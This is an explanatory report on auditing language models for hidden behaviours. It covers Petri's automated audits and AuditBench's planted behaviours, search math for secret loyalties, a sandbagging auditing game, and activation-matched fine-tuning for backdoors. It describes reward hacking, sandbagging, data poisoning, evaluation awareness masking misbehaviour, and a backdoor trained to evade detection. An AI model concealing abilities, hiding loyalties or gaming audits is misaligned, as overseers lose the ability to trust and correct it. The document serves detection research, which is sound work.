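### How Petri builds and scores a situation

Petri is a free tool that automates the conversational part of an audit. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes its three models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge.

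1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation. In one example, the auditor poses as a partner in a wealth management firm and asks the target for investment advice. The files it supplies reveal that the firm will reprogram the target tomorrow to push every client into risky investments.
2. The auditor invents the files, tools and messages, and plays the user over many turns. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach.
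3. The judge picks out key quotations from the transcript, then scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid being shut down.
4. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revise the seeds.

The second version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), added 70 seeds:

| | Petri (October 2025) | Petri 2.0 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | 111 | 181 |
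| Auditor models | 5 | 2 |
| Conversations with each target | 555 | 362 |
| Judges' scores of those conversations | 2,775 | 1,086 |

These situations vary widely, but none come from real use. The average scores therefore do not estimate how often a model misbehaves, and Anthropic warns that they are rarely useful except for comparing models.

Evaluation awareness can also make a target look safer than it is. Petri 2.0 has a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together with more realistic seeds, the filter reduced expressed evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the added realism also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets overlooked them.

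In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0 came out at the same time. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can run the tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in real use. Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth.

The scores depend heavily on what information the auditor is given. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks, and scored it from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, the average score for one auditor-target pair fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, the average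 for one pair rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase remained when they gave it only the benchmark's abstract. Each average came from about 20 conversations, but differences this large mean that a low score can reflect the auditor's briefing as much as the target's behaviour.

### Performance on models with known faults

An early red-teaming agent, which Anthropic built for its audit of Claude 4, found seven of ten planted behaviours, although people had to review many transcripts to identify the behaviours. For *AuditBench*, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into a model in four ways, which gave 56 models. An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

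| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation and transcripts from Petri's first version | 30.9% |
| Ordinary conversation and assisted text completion, the best tool | 58.0% |

Petri's transcripts lowered the investigator's overall success rate but helped it find some behaviours. It recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. Its successes in finding a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators with the transcripts asked the target far fewer questions of their own. Petri's default seeds also concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours. The announcements of Petri 2.0 and 3.0 do not report how well the newer versions find planted behaviours.

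In assisted text completion, another model writes many varied openings, and the target continues each one as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot. This worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest models, which had learned from examples and were then trained more strongly against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

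Interpretability tools helped only a little with the easiest models and made audits of the hardest less successful. This seems to contradict the replay of the 2025 audit, in which the tools were key. The difference may come from how the red teams trained the models or how well the agents used the tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours can vary a lot with the training method and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Auditors therefore have no good reason yet to rely on a single kind of tool.

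### Searching for an unknown beneficiary

A secret loyalty to a person or organisation is harder to look for than flattery because auditors may not know whom the model favours or when it does so.

Suppose the auditors list 100 conditions, such as the language, the topic or the user's job, and 50 possible beneficiaries, such as governments and companies. Testing each pair 20 times takes

100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 runs

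This is 276 times as many conversations as Petri 2.0 ran with each model. If the loyalty has one condition and one beneficiary, only 20 of the runs can reveal it. By the formula for finding a trigger, those 20 runs have a 99% chance of revealing the loyalty at least once if it has a one-in-five chance of appearing in each run, but only a 64% chance if it has a one-in-20 chance.

Knowing the beneficiary in advance cuts the search to 2,000 runs. If the loyalty instead depends on two of the 100 conditions at once, the search must cover 4,950 pairs and takes almost five million runs. Lamerton and Roger found that conversation-based audits rarely detected loyalties that appear only under narrow conditions unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured.

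A large developer could carry out 100,000 runs, since OpenAI's deployment simulations used more conversations than that, but deciding which results are meaningful is harder.

### Telling favouritism from ordinary error

Ordinary models sometimes favour a company or a politician by mistake. Suppose this happens in 5% of runs, and the auditors flag any pair of condition and beneficiary that shows favouritism in at least five of its 20 runs. With 5,000 pairs, they will flag about 13 by chance. A real loyalty that shows in 40% of runs would be flagged 95% of the time, but it would be one of about 14 flagged pairs. Running each flagged pair another 200 times would identify the real loyalty, because it should show in about 80 of those runs, compared with about ten for a chance result.

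Repetition cannot rule out a steady bias with an innocent cause. A model might consistently recommend a famous company because its training data contain a lot of praise for it. Matched controls deal with this by changing one thing at a time. Auditors put another beneficiary in the same prompts, and they give the same prompts to a version of the model without the suspect training. In this invented example, company A is the suspected beneficiary and B is a similar company:

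| | Favours A | Favours B in the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 30% | 12% |
| Version without the suspect training | 14% | 11% |

The suspect model favours A over B by 18 percentage points and the other version by 3, so the suspect training accounts for about 15 points. Auditors would need about 190 runs in each of the four cells for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level. With 20 runs per cell, they would probably miss it.

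Lamerton and Roger used both kinds of control, and their results show why auditors need them. When the auditor knew exactly what to look for, the smallest model gave replies that looked loyal in 70% of audits before loyalty training and 40% after it. Without the untrained version for comparison, an auditor would have taken the 40% as strong evidence of loyalty training. Swapping the beneficiary was more informative. In a separate test, a larger model gave loyal replies 18% of the time for the true beneficiary and 4% to 8% of the time for four alternatives.

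Auditing games need models without planted behaviour for the same reason. The 2025 audit and *AuditBench* contain only models with planted behaviour, so neither measures false alarms. An *AuditBench* investigator has to make ten guesses, so it would report ten behaviours even for a model that had none planted.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, in which a blue team tried to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were innocent models with harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity, the blue team flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. It classified one model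 correctly, two fewer than if it had called every model innocent.

The blue team then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the models that were sandbagging, but it sometimes improved models that were not, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Five models and one team are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the result shows that skilled auditors can mistake harmless oddities for deception.

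### Comparing the model with a trained imitation

Activation-matched fine-tuning, a method from September 2026, does not require a list of conditions or beneficiaries. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect's internal activity with that of an imitation:

1. They choose a publicly available model that they assume is clean.
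2. They train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations (its internal activity) in every layer.
3. They give both models a wider range of prompts and score each prompt by how much the activations still differ:

score = Σ over layers ‖imitation's activations − suspect's activations‖

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the planted behaviour. A high score therefore marks a prompt on which the suspect behaves unusually. The student models in the TrojAI programme worked on a similar principle.

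Prompts close to the trigger also get high scores. In one test, the researchers planted a reaction to users who express an obsession with Harry Potter. They sorted 5,180 prompts into 518 groups by topic. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first even though it did not set off the reaction, so an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger would have had a good lead.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with seven to nine billion parameters:

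| Suspect models | Result |
|---|---|
| Eight with backdoors | Prompts containing the trigger scored far above normal for all eight |
| One that underperforms on multiple-choice tests | Strong signal, including for the general multiple-choice format |
| One trained to cheat on coding tasks | The only relevant group ranked first |
| Two Chinese models, tested for political censorship | Weak signal, with no relevant group in the top ten for one of them |

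These are rankings of prompts, and the study does not give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for whole models. The false-alarm rate matters because some group always ranks first, even in a clean model. Auditors who investigated every group in the top 5% would have about 26 to examine whether or not the model had a backdoor. The result for the eight backdoored models also comes from prompts that contain the trigger, which a real auditor would not have. Groups near a trigger generally gave a weaker signal.

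The method is little help against a trigger such as a random password, since no ordinary prompt resembles it. It also needs access to the suspect model's internals and a clean model to start from. The researchers placed a few of the 518 groups near triggers on purpose, and the same AI model wrote the prompts and judged their relevance. When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, the backdoor worked less than half the time, but in one version the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place. They tried this with only one backdoor. They also caution that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

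### Training data and records of origin

Auditors who inspect the training data don't have to guess the trigger, because the examples that taught a behaviour usually contain both the condition and the response. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples of 100 training conversations for concerning signs. It identified planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though a smaller share of its top-rated samples were real cases at that level. At 3%, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one planted example.

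Random samples are much less useful for the huge collections of text used in pretraining. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Among 250 million documents, that is one in a million, so a random sample of 100,000 would probably miss them all. Auditors would have to search the whole collection and would need some idea of what to search for. Some harmful examples also look innocent when read one at a time.

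Auditors can use what they find in the data to improve the behavioural tests. If they find 200 conversations that praise one mining company to users in Chile, they can add that country and company to their lists and run the matched controls on that pair. The tests then show whether the model learned anything from those conversations, which auditors cannot tell from the data alone.

Auditors can use a record of a model's origin, listing every training set, every later change and who made it, to check that nobody trained the model further on data they haven't seen. They can also use it to identify the earlier version they need as a matched control. The tamper-resistant records that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would make this history harder to falsify afterwards, although a developer could still leave something out when making the record. A model downloaded from a public website may have no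 such record.

### What a clean audit supports

There is a good case for making broad conversational audits the first check on a new model, because they are quick, don't require access to the model's internals, and find problems. An audit that finds a serious fault in an afternoon is worth running even if it misses others. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent uncovered behaviours that the company later described in its safety report on Claude 4. The UK's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

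Critics object to treating a clean audit result as evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Two models can give the same answers to every question in an audit and still answer other questions differently. Lamerton and Roger cite Casper and colleagues, who argue that a rigorous audit requires more than access to a model's outputs.

However, more access does not always help. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that auditors with enough data and computing power can do some tasks as well with outputs alone as with internal access, but that internal access is critical for other tasks. In its tests of lie detection, access to the model's internal activity did not seem to help detect kinds of deception absent from the detector's training data. It recommends that audit rules specify the access, data and computing power needed for each purpose.

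The two views are compatible because a single example can reveal a fault, but claiming its absence requires an argument about everything the auditors did not try. If all 100,000 runs in the earlier search came back clean, the 20 runs for each pair would support only the claim that favouritism occurs less than 14% of the time for that pair. They would provide no evidence about anything beyond the 100 conditions and 50 beneficiaries tested. A developer could reasonably cite that result in a safety case as an upper bound on favouritism within the listed pairs. The developer would also need evidence from the training data, the model's internals and the records of its origin to argue that the model has no secret loyalty at all, and even then some doubt would remain.
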